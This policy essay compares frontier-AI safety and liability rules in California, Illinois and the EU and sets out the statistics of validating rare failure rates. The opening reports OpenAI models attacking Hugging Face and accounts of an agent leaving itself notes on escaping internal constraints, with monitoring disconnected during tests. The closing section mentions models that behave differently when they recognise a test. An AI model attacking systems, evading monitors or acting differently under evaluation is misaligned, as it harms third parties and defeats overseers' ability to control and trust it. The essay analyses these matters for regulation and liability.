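In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a repository for open-source AI tools. KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed its role voluntarily.

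SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, caused by either the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A break-in at a software company would rarely qualify under these three. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers and officials could argue for a long time about that last condition. New York and Illinois use nearly the same four definitions, so their shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped.

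The transparency report wouldn't have helped much either, because some of the models involved had not been released. For internal use, California requires only that large developers confidentially send a summary of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

Other laws may fill part of the gap. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. The letter quotes accounts of earlier warning signs. According to one, an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints; according to others, monitoring systems had been disconnected during tests. If those accounts are accurate, OpenAI had the most useful safety records months before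 the attack, in a form that it had no clear duty to show anyone.

OpenAI opposed an earlier version of the law but has since asked California to strengthen it. An obvious change would be to require reports of near misses, as American nuclear rules require reports of errors in accepted calculations.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

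The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires two main documents. The Framework sets out how the company assesses and manages systemic risk in general, and the Model Report applies the Framework to one model.

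The code gives developers less discretion than SB 53 does. A signatory has to define measurable tiers of risk in its Framework, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. In the Model Report, it has to justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, state its safety margins, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions closely resemble the critical assumptions in a tax agreement, although the developer writes them alone.

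Companies give both documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The public may get only summaries. In California, by contrast, anyone can read the framework, but officials don't automatically receive anything fuller about a released model. The European arrangement is better suited to technical scrutiny because a company can describe a weakness to the AI Office without revealing it to attackers, but outsiders have to trust that the office's staff read the documents carefully.

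The AI Office does not approve the model before release, and accepting a report without comment doesn't bind the Office. The Commission can later demand more information, conduct its own evaluation of the model, or order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if they give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information, or refuse to let it evaluate a model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times California's limit for one violation, though the Commission may well impose much less.

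### One framework for California and Brussels

A company that operates in both California and the EU can try to satisfy both sets of rules with a single document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, is meant to serve as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its EU Framework. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU.

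The document combines California's definitions with those in the EU code. It uses California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Manipulation comes from the EU code and has no counterpart in California's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI gives three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, which it considers better handled by monitoring after release.

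Some of the commitments are fairly strong. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. It treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, which is appropriately cautious for a safety claim. It sets in advance the test scores that indicate a model may have reached a new tier, and it documents the foreseeable conditions that would undermine its justification for release.

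But the public document doesn't give the scores. OpenAI also reserves the final decision for "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Holistic judgement is sensible when tests are as unreliable as METR found them to be for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a rigid rule could force a company to ignore good evidence that a model was dangerous. But with such a broad standard, an outsider could hardly ever prove that OpenAI had reached the wrong answer under its own rules. A prosecutor would find it easier to show that OpenAI had skipped a step, for example by releasing a model without a written justification.

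The commitment to keep Model Reports up to date is fairly loose. OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if it counts the model as similarly safe or safer under the code. For a company that releases models often, the second exception could apply much of the time, even while an older model is still widely used.

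The new document also changes the possible grounds for a complaint like the Midas Project's. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework as a separate statement of its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts under SB 53, a breach of the Preparedness Framework alone would presumably no longer be a failure to comply, although misleading the public about it could still be illegal. In the newer document, OpenAI also promises "appropriate" safeguards without specifying which ones apply to each tier.

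Companies have a reason for this besides evasion. A company that makes every internal goal legally binding will soon set fewer goals, or at least write fewer of them down. But the more enforceable document is then also the vaguer one, and a regulator that wanted firmer commitments would have to negotiate for them.

### Europe's nearest equivalents to prior agreement

The AI Act has three devices that give a developer some certainty in advance.

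The code itself is the weakest. A developer may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until European standards bodies produce suitable standards. But under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission can still find a violation. If it does, it must take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine. A developer that hasn't signed must show compliance by some other adequate means, and will probably face more questions from the AI Office.

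Harmonised standards offer more, because a developer that follows one gets a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. If a standard specified how to test a model's hacking ability, the Commission would start by presuming that a developer using that test had met that part of the law. The presumption would not extend to dangers the standard left out. The same standard also applies to every developer, so companies can't individually bargain for easier tests, though they can try to influence the people who write it.

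The third device, the regulatory sandbox, comes closest to an agreement with a particular company. In this supervised programme, a national authority and a company agree a plan for developing and testing an AI system for a limited time before it goes on the market. Under Article 57(12), as adopted in 2024, the authorities cannot fine a participant for infringing the Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The participant remains liable for any damage the experiment does to other people.

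Suppose a company tests an AI system that sorts patients in a hospital waiting room, and follows the agreed plan exactly. The system overlooks a patient with a serious infection, and the patient is injured as a result. The authority couldn't fine the company under the Act, but the patient could still claim compensation under ordinary liability law. Penalty protection in tax works in much the same way.

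When testing ends, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use to help show that its system complies. The agreement is therefore still of some use after testing, though it doesn't settle whether the system complies.

A frontier developer could not easily use this protection as it stands. National authorities run the sandboxes, mainly for particular AI systems, but the Commission supervises general-purpose models and fines their developers, so a national authority's promise might not bind it. The protection also concerns what happens during the experiment, while the larger worry about a frontier model is what happens after millions of people have access to it. The rule could be copied for models with little redrafting, but officials would have to decide how long the protection lasted after release.

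### Swapping one regulator's rules for another's

American states are also beginning to accept compliance with rules set by others. California can designate federal incident-reporting requirements that are at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer that declares that it intends to follow those requirements then satisfies the state's reporting rules, but if it breaks the federal requirements, it also violates California law.

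Illinois goes further. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must designate any federal rules that match its own on incident reporting, catastrophic risk reduction and independent audits. A developer could then follow one set of rules for all three. Without the audit condition, a company might avoid audits, the state's most demanding requirement, by choosing a federal scheme that didn't require them.

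A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, offers a way to comply that looks more like an advance agreement. A developer would count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, or if it signed an agreement with a federal agency that met specified conditions. The bill would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers.

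The federal route appeals to developers because they could negotiate once with an agency that has technical staff instead of explaining themselves to several states. Its value to everyone else would depend on the agreement's conditions. Illinois would learn more from an agreement that named the tests, the thresholds and the events that reopen it than from most published frameworks. If the agreement only committed the company to cooperate with federal testers, the state would give up a duty it could enforce for a promise that only the federal agency could enforce.

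## How documents can change liability after harm

If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital gets none of these fines, so it has to sue the developer for compensation. A legislature can decide beforehand how much the developer's records will help its defense. Existing laws give developers anything from a slight advantage to complete protection.

### From evidence to immunity

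These rules run roughly from the weakest protection for the defendant to the strongest:

| Effect | A rule that works this way | What happens to the injured person's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | California's SB 813, as enacted in 2026 | The court weighs an audit along with everything else |
| Rebuttable presumption | Texas law on products that meet mandatory federal safety standards | It fails unless the claimant shows that the standard was inadequate or that the maker misled the government |
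| Affirmative defence | Ohio's 2018 data-protection law | A negligence claim over a data breach fails if the business proves that its security programme followed a recognised framework |
| No punitive damages | New Jersey's rule for drugs with FDA approval | Compensation remains available |
| Cap | The Price-Anderson Act, for nuclear accidents | Compensation stops at a fixed total |
| Full immunity | Michigan's rule for drugs with FDA approval, until 2024 | It fails, with exceptions for fraud and bribery |

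The order is only approximate. Losing punitive damages matters less to an injured person than losing the whole claim to an affirmative defence. The effect of a cap depends on its amount, and a low enough cap is close to immunity.

New Jersey's rule is the closest of these to penalty protection in tax. A patient injured by an approved drug can still claim compensation, but generally can't get punitive damages unless the maker knowingly withheld or misrepresented information that it had to give the FDA. Michigan went further in the 1990s and protected makers of approved drugs from nearly all product liability claims. No other state protected them as fully, and Michigan's legislature repealed the rule in 2023.

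The Texas, New Jersey and Michigan rules all depend on a federal standard or approval. Frontier AI has neither, so legislators who want to protect careful developers must either find somebody to certify those developers or rely on documents the developers write themselves.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

California state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state's Attorney General to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" that would certify AI models and applications. Under the March 2025 version, certification at the time of an injury would have been "an affirmative defense to liability", except for intentional misconduct.

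The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, described this defence as "near total immunity". The defence protected any defendant, including companies that merely used a certified product. In the analysis's hypothetical example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer.

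Supporters of SB 813 thought it would get companies to cooperate before anyone was hurt. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praises the bill for rewarding early action and giving developers more predictability than litigation does. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that a company can already tell a court that it followed a good standard, and that victims shouldn't lose their rights if the standard was bad. The lawyers have an interest in keeping lawsuits possible, but their argument is hard to answer while nobody knows which AI standards are good.

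In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with "a rebuttable presumption of due care" that applied only to developers. A claimant could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This protection was probably much weaker than it sounds, because a hospital suing for negligence already has to produce evidence that the developer was careless, and that evidence would apparently have been enough to overcome the presumption. The certificate might still have impressed a jury.

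The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that the presumption could encourage new claims and make cases more complex, costing the courts about $10,500 in staff time per day. The committee held the bill on 23 May 2025, according to BillTrack50, and this stopped it for the year.

Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the bill's sponsor, Fathom, said in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that the organisation planned to bring the bill back with a different type of legal protection. The January 2026 version renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs) and put a new state commission in charge of them. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability rule among the bill's provisions. TechNet, a trade association, complained that the bill now "lacks clear incentives". The complaint was fair because an audit costs money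 and the bill no longer offered much in return.

By the summer, the bill had become a plan for voluntary standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a minimum standard for obeying state law and an advanced standard for developers that substantially exceed it. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself create liability. Before passing the bill, legislators dropped the commission and gave its work to the state's existing Government Operations Agency.

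Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Its only provision on lawsuits over AI harm is section 8898.4(b). Under that section, as quoted in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified under the law "is relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

A court could probably have considered such an audit anyway. The sentence makes it harder for a claimant to keep the audit out of the case and prevents a developer from arguing that the audit settles the case. It also mentions only that an audit took place, not whether the model passed. A developer could point out that it hired an auditor, and the hospital could presumably reply by showing the jury what the auditor found.

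A law firm's summary on Mondaq calls the phrase unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The text of SB 813 doesn't instruct courts to reduce damages, though, and it doesn't require any developer to have an audit.

### What the executive order added

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward some of the law's deadlines. The agency must now publish the criteria for designating IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the law required. In the order, Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November on stationing IVOs inside AI companies, verifying companies' safety frameworks, reporting incidents and shutting down dangerous models.

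The recommendations were published in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates to 16 November. The governor's office announced the report two days later. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report proposes baseline standards set by the state, a state power to order emergency shutdowns, and compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment.

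CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license the IVOs and should consider assigning them to developers instead of letting developers choose. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days.

None of the proposals in Governor Newsom's announcement changes who compensates an injured person. If audits become compulsory, there is less reason to offer protection from lawsuits in return, because the state no longer has to persuade anyone to take part. The recommendations need legislation, and Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom said in late November he had drafted it and wanted it passed within 30 days.

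In the same week as the recommendations, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it liable for cyberattacks by its agents. The case may show how a court uses a developer's internal safety records before anyone has completed an audit under SB 813.

### Dean Ball's bargain

The early SB 813 resembled a proposal by Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House on AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he suggests a voluntary exchange:

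1. A government body licenses private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers.
2. A developer that wants certification chooses one of these organisations, which audits it regularly.
3. A certified developer gets a safe harbour from tort claims (civil claims for wrongful harm) when somebody else misuses its model.
4. The developer loses the protection if it breaks the standards or behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
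5. The government can withdraw the licence of an organisation that neglects its job.

Ball's proposed safe harbour is narrower than the one in the March 2025 version of SB 813. Ball's covers misuse by customers, while the bill's covered any personal injury or property damage that a certified model caused. Unlike Ball's proposal, the bill also protected reckless developers.

Ball defends the exchange by arguing that lawsuits are a poor way to make safety rules for a new general-purpose technology. A jury decides one case at a time, years after the developer made its choices, and two juries may disagree. With certification, the developer would know in advance what it had to do. Private certifiers could also hire specialists and revise their standards faster than a government agency.

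Most of the objections to SB 813 also apply to Ball's proposal. The Judiciary Committee's analysis points out that certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, and argues that a certified company would have little reason to look for dangers beyond the certifier's requirements. A coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy thought the best option was simply to make AI developers submit to regulation, as makers of other hazardous products must.

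Limiting the safe harbour to misuse solves only part of this problem, because some of the worst harms that developers test for, such as an attack on a power grid or a home-made pathogen, are misuse. The person who commits the crime will rarely be able to pay for the harm, so under Ball's proposal the victims of a careless but certified developer would often have nobody to collect damages from.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for the opposite policy, making developers more liable than they are now. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers that no certifier knows about, and can find them more easily than anyone outside the company. Ball could fairly reply that this works only if the developer can predict what a court will hold against it. But unpredictability is a reason to clarify the standard of care, and doesn't by itself justify excusing a careless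 developer from paying.

### Protection for publishing

Illinois's bill SB 3444 required less than Ball does. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, a developer would not be responsible for massive harms if it had publicly posted detailed safety and transparency plans and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Massive harms included death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage.

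The bill would therefore have protected a developer that was merely careless, because recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. The protection would also have applied only to very large harms, so a developer whose carelessness caused $1 billion of damage could have avoided the ordinary lawsuits that one causing $900 million would have faced. If legislators wanted this threshold because only catastrophic claims could bankrupt a developer, a cap on damages would make more sense, since victims would at least get something.

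OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic backed another bill, SB 3261, which would have required independent audits and incident reports. Neither bill seems to have become law. Governor JB Pritzker instead signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). That law requires yearly audits but gives developers no protection from lawsuits.

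Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a federal bill, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, in June 2025. It covers AI products used by professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. If a doctor relied on an AI system that misread a scan, the patient couldn't sue the developer over the error, provided the developer had met the bill's conditions. The developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how the system performs and where it fails, and a model specification, which sets out how the system should behave. It would also have to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way the system can fail. The bill wouldn't protect developers from liability for recklessness or wilful misconduct.

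The RISE Act is easier to defend than SB 3444 because the documents go to a professional who can use them to avoid a mistake, and the patient can still sue that professional for malpractice. A person injured in a large cyberattack has no such professional to sue. The RISE Act still has a weakness, because a doctor can't check for a fault that the developer missed. If the doctor had been careful, the patient would then have no claim against either of them. The Senate referred the bill to committee and does not appear to have voted on it since.

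*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has more recently taken an interest in liability as a way of enforcing AI safety. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, reports that the president's Super Intelligence Force wants agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If that account is right, the two policies could fit together, since companies could avoid some government penalties by reporting promptly and still have to compensate the people they harmed.

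### Nuclear accidents and the price of a cap

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies didn't want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. The Act limits the industry's total liability for an accident and requires the industry to have money ready to pay claims up to that limit.

The operator of a large reactor now has to carry $500 million of insurance, which pays first. If the damage exceeds that, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, including a surcharge for legal costs. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion:

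$500 million + (95 × $166 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

Above that, Congress has promised to consider further measures, which could include payments from public funds, but no victim has a right to a particular sum. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier and much lower cap, $560 million, in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It noted that without the Act, victims might have had to collect from a bankrupt utility.

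In return for the cap, operators give up several defences in the worst accidents, so victims don't have to prove negligence. This applies when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The commission has never declared one, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and costs for that accident.

An operator's liability cap doesn't depend on its safety documents or its safety record. The licensing system deals with differences in safety records. Compliance can still matter in an ordinary negligence claim. In the Three Mile Island litigation, a federal appeals court held in 1995 that federal radiation limits set the standard of care.

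Nuclear operators can raise nearly $16 billion together because there are so many reactors. An AI version with five frontier developers paying $166 million each would add only $830 million, so it would need much larger contributions or a much lower cap.

### Government review of anti-terrorism products

The SAFETY Act of 2002 is closer to tying AI liability to pre-deployment documentation, because a seller must submit evidence before it gets any liability protection. Congress passed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when companies worried that they could face enormous claims if they sold a security product and terrorists got past it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) offers two main levels of protection.

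To apply for a *designation*, the seller describes the technology, gives evidence that it works and reports its insurance. DHS then decides how much insurance the seller must carry, and that amount caps the seller's liability for an act of terrorism. The seller can't owe punitive damages. Claimants must sue in federal court, and the seller pays for non-economic harm such as pain only in proportion to its share of responsibility.

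For a *certification*, DHS also reviews the design to determine whether the technology will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. The seller provides safety and hazard analyses. If DHS certifies the technology, a court must presume that the seller has the "government contractor defence", which can defeat the claim entirely. A claimant can overcome the presumption only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving DHS information.

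The fraud exception is useful because it makes the seller's protection depend on an honest file. A company that hides a bad test risks losing that protection when it is sued. But if DHS approves a bad product in good faith, the injured person bears the loss.

Courts have had almost no opportunity to test the Act, because its protections apply only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an act of terrorism has occurred. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM Resorts argued that the Act blocked victims' claims because its security contractor had a certification. The Secretary had not made that determination. MGM later agreed to pay up to $800 million to settle, and no court decided whether the Act blocked the claims.

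The review also suits a product with one defined use, such as an explosives scanner. Many of the most dangerous uses of a general-purpose model are ones the developer did not intend.

### The European Union turns the records around

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, lets an injured person use the developer's records. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must still normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

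The directive helps with this proof in stages:

- A claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- If the developer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
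- If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the technology is so complex, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions. It can also use the state-of-the-art defence, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so a developer can't succeed by showing that its own staff didn't know about a weakness that other researchers had published. If the developer keeps control of a model after release, later knowledge counts too. EU countries may remove the defence for some types of product.

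If a developer's file contains a test that revealed the weakness, the developer can therefore hardly claim that nobody could have discovered it. A thorough file without any such finding helps the developer but does not settle the question, because the claimant may find the weakness described elsewhere.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital could not use it to recover lost revenue. Individuals can't claim for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The directive also doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

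EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the new directive directly against a private company. Two patients hurt by the same model could therefore have different rights for a while, depending on where they live and which version harmed them.

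### Who pays for a $500 million attack

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to shut down a hospital chain's computers. Sixty patients die or suffer serious injuries, and their losses come to $300 million. The hospitals lose another $200 million.

The criminals have no money to pay damages. The model had passed an independent auditor's tests under an approved standard, but the developer's records show that a manager refused one tester's request for two more weeks to try better hacking tools. A jury that heard all of this would find the developer careless but not reckless.

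| Rule | The developer and its insurers pay | The patients and hospitals bear |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 as enacted | $500 million | Nothing |
| SB 813 as it stood in March 2025 | Nothing | $500 million |
| A cap like the SAFETY Act's, with $100 million of insurance | $100 million | $400 million |
| The EU directive | $300 million, if the court finds the model defective | $200 million, unless another law helps the hospitals |

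Under the enacted SB 813, the developer's liability depends on how the jury weighs the refusal against the audit. If the audit persuaded the jury that the developer had been careful enough, the developer would owe nothing. The March 2025 version would have taken that decision away from the jury, and the refusal would not have mattered.

The third row assumes that Congress has extended the SAFETY Act's cap to AI models, that the developer has only the basic designation and that the attack counts as terrorism. A developer with a certification might owe nothing. In the EU, the patients would use the record of the refusal to argue that the model was less safe than people could expect. If the developer held that record and didn't disclose it after a court order, the court would have to presume that the model was defective.

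New Jersey's rule on punitive damages would change little here, since carelessness alone rarely leads to such damages. SB 3444 would also have left the developer liable, because fewer than 100 people were hurt and the damage was below $1 billion. Under the bill as CBS News describes it, another 40 serious injuries might have reduced the developer's liability from $500 million to zero.

### Do good records lower a developer's exposure?

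Kierans and colleagues argued in 2025 that better documentation would make frontier AI safer and reduce liability for responsible developers. The hospital example gives a reason to doubt the claim about liability, because the developer's good records helped the hospitals win under the enacted SB 813.

Companies' own safety tests have been used against them in cases involving other products. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, reduced from the jury's $125 million, for a boy severely burned when a Ford Pinto caught fire. The evidence included Ford's own crash tests, which had shown the fuel tank was vulnerable. Skipping those tests would have strengthened Ford's legal position without making its customers any safer.

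Kierans and colleagues could reply that Ford wasn't a responsible developer, because it learned of the Pinto's danger and didn't fix it. That is a good answer for the Pinto but a less convincing one for AI, where careful testing will almost always find more weaknesses than a company can fix before release. A responsible developer will have a long list of known problems and a reason for accepting each one, and after an accident, a jury will read that list knowing which problem caused it.

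Some evidence from medicine suggests that openness can lower liability. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in the state. Because the hospitals offered money as well as information, this is rather weak support for documentation alone.

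The claim that documentation improves safety is harder to test. Writing down why a known problem is acceptable probably makes people think harder about it, and it lets colleagues object. But a company that fears its records will be used against it in court may tell staff to discuss problems by phone instead. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, and the EU's presumption applies when a developer doesn't disclose evidence it has. Neither rule does much when a developer doesn't record a test, or avoids running one because it fears the result.

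An agreed method could help here because it would list the tests and records in advance. A court could then see that a result was missing and presume it was bad. A legislature could combine this with New Jersey's approach and rule out punitive damages for a developer that had disclosed everything, including bad test results. Such a rule would have given Ford's engineers more reason to report their crash results, and the burned passenger would still have received compensation. However, the developer in the hospital example would still face the $500 million, so its lawyers might well keep advising people to write less.

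## Why frontier risk is harder to estimate than a price

In the tax example, the middle half of the independent distributors earned between 2% and 5% of sales, so the top of the range was 2.5 times the bottom. Parry, Williams and colleagues report a much wider spread in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a Forecasting Research Institute study. They asked 77 forecasters how likely it was that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, so the top of the range was 200 times the bottom.

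Thirty of the forecasters were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were biosecurity experts and virologists, so ignorance of the subject probably doesn't explain the spread. The distributors' margins come from real accounts and vary because companies differ, whereas the forecasters were all estimating the same number, so most of them must be far from the true value. A regulator that accepted any estimate within the middle half of expert opinion would be copying the tax rule without the facts that justify it.

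A price and a catastrophe differ in four ways that matter here:

| | A price between related companies | The yearly chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable cases | Independent companies with published accounts | Earlier models, whose true risk nobody knows |
| Repeated observations | Thousands of sales a year | Usually no catastrophes at all |
| Stability over time | The business often stays much the same for years | The model, its tools, attackers and defences all change |
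| Correction afterwards | The company pays the difference with interest | Nobody can reverse a death, or easily tell a good estimate from good luck |

A developer might cite its own earlier models as comparable cases. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for how much confidence such a record supports. If someone starts with no opinion about a development method, and it has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer with eight successes out of eight, that is 9/10, which leaves a one-in-ten chance of failure and is a poor basis for claiming a one-in-ten-million risk. Even 9/10 is probably too generous, because the formula assumes that the ninth model resembles the other eight and that all eight met their safety targets, which the absence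 of a disaster doesn't establish.

Change over time also makes old data less useful. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the nonprofit SaferAI, that cybercrime figures more than a year old may not describe the present. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but now increasingly just steals them. A tax agreement can use a critical assumption to handle a change in the business as an exception, but in AI change is normal.

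Backtesting, which means comparing earlier predictions with what later happened, doesn't help much either. Suppose a developer claims a yearly risk of catastrophe of one in ten million when the true figure is one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is still 0.999^10, or about 99%, so the developer's record would almost certainly look the same as if its claim were correct.

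### Thirty thousand clean tests

Developers can at least test a model many times before release. Suppose testers make n attempts to get dangerous help from a model and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of a completely clean run would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

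The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean attempts, the testers can claim a success rate below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean attempts. If one attempt succeeds, they need about 47,000 attempts in total.

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues set the objective of keeping the chance of a catastrophe below one in ten million per year, so the natural trial is a year of use. Showing this by observation alone would take 30 million years without a catastrophe.

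Littlewood and Strigini made the general argument about aircraft. Civil airliners had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. That limit still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They showed that if a system has run for some time without failing, an observer with no earlier opinion about it can give only even odds that it will run that long again without failing. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the system run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

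An observer who already has a favourable opinion of a system needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that opinion. In one of their examples, somebody who wants to conclude that a system will typically run for a million hours, after testing it for only 1,000, more or less has to believe in the million hours before the test starts.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the lowest failure probability anyone can validate for software depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They deny that their original paper set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, although readers have often credited it with one. They add that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, and that doubts now concern other matters, such as whether the testing software itself is trustworthy.

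This describes language models quite well, since sending a model 30,000 prompts is cheap and another program can grade the answers. But the 3/n rule holds only if the trials are independent and representative of real use, and trials in AI tests are usually neither.

Testers tend to produce many prompts by rewording a smaller number of ideas. Suppose they think of 100 tricks for getting round a model's safeguards and write 300 versions of each. If all the versions of a trick tend to succeed or fail together, the 30,000 prompts provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 3%, which is 300 times higher than the testers might think. A grading program that misses a certain kind of dangerous answer will miss it every time, so running more prompts won't reveal the error.

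The tests are unrepresentative mainly because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. They keep looking until something works, and then they may share it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that test results from one environment can't currently predict how reliable the same software will be in another, even when the two environments are sites that use the same operating system. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it would make the test unrepresentative even if the testers had copied real users' prompts exactly.

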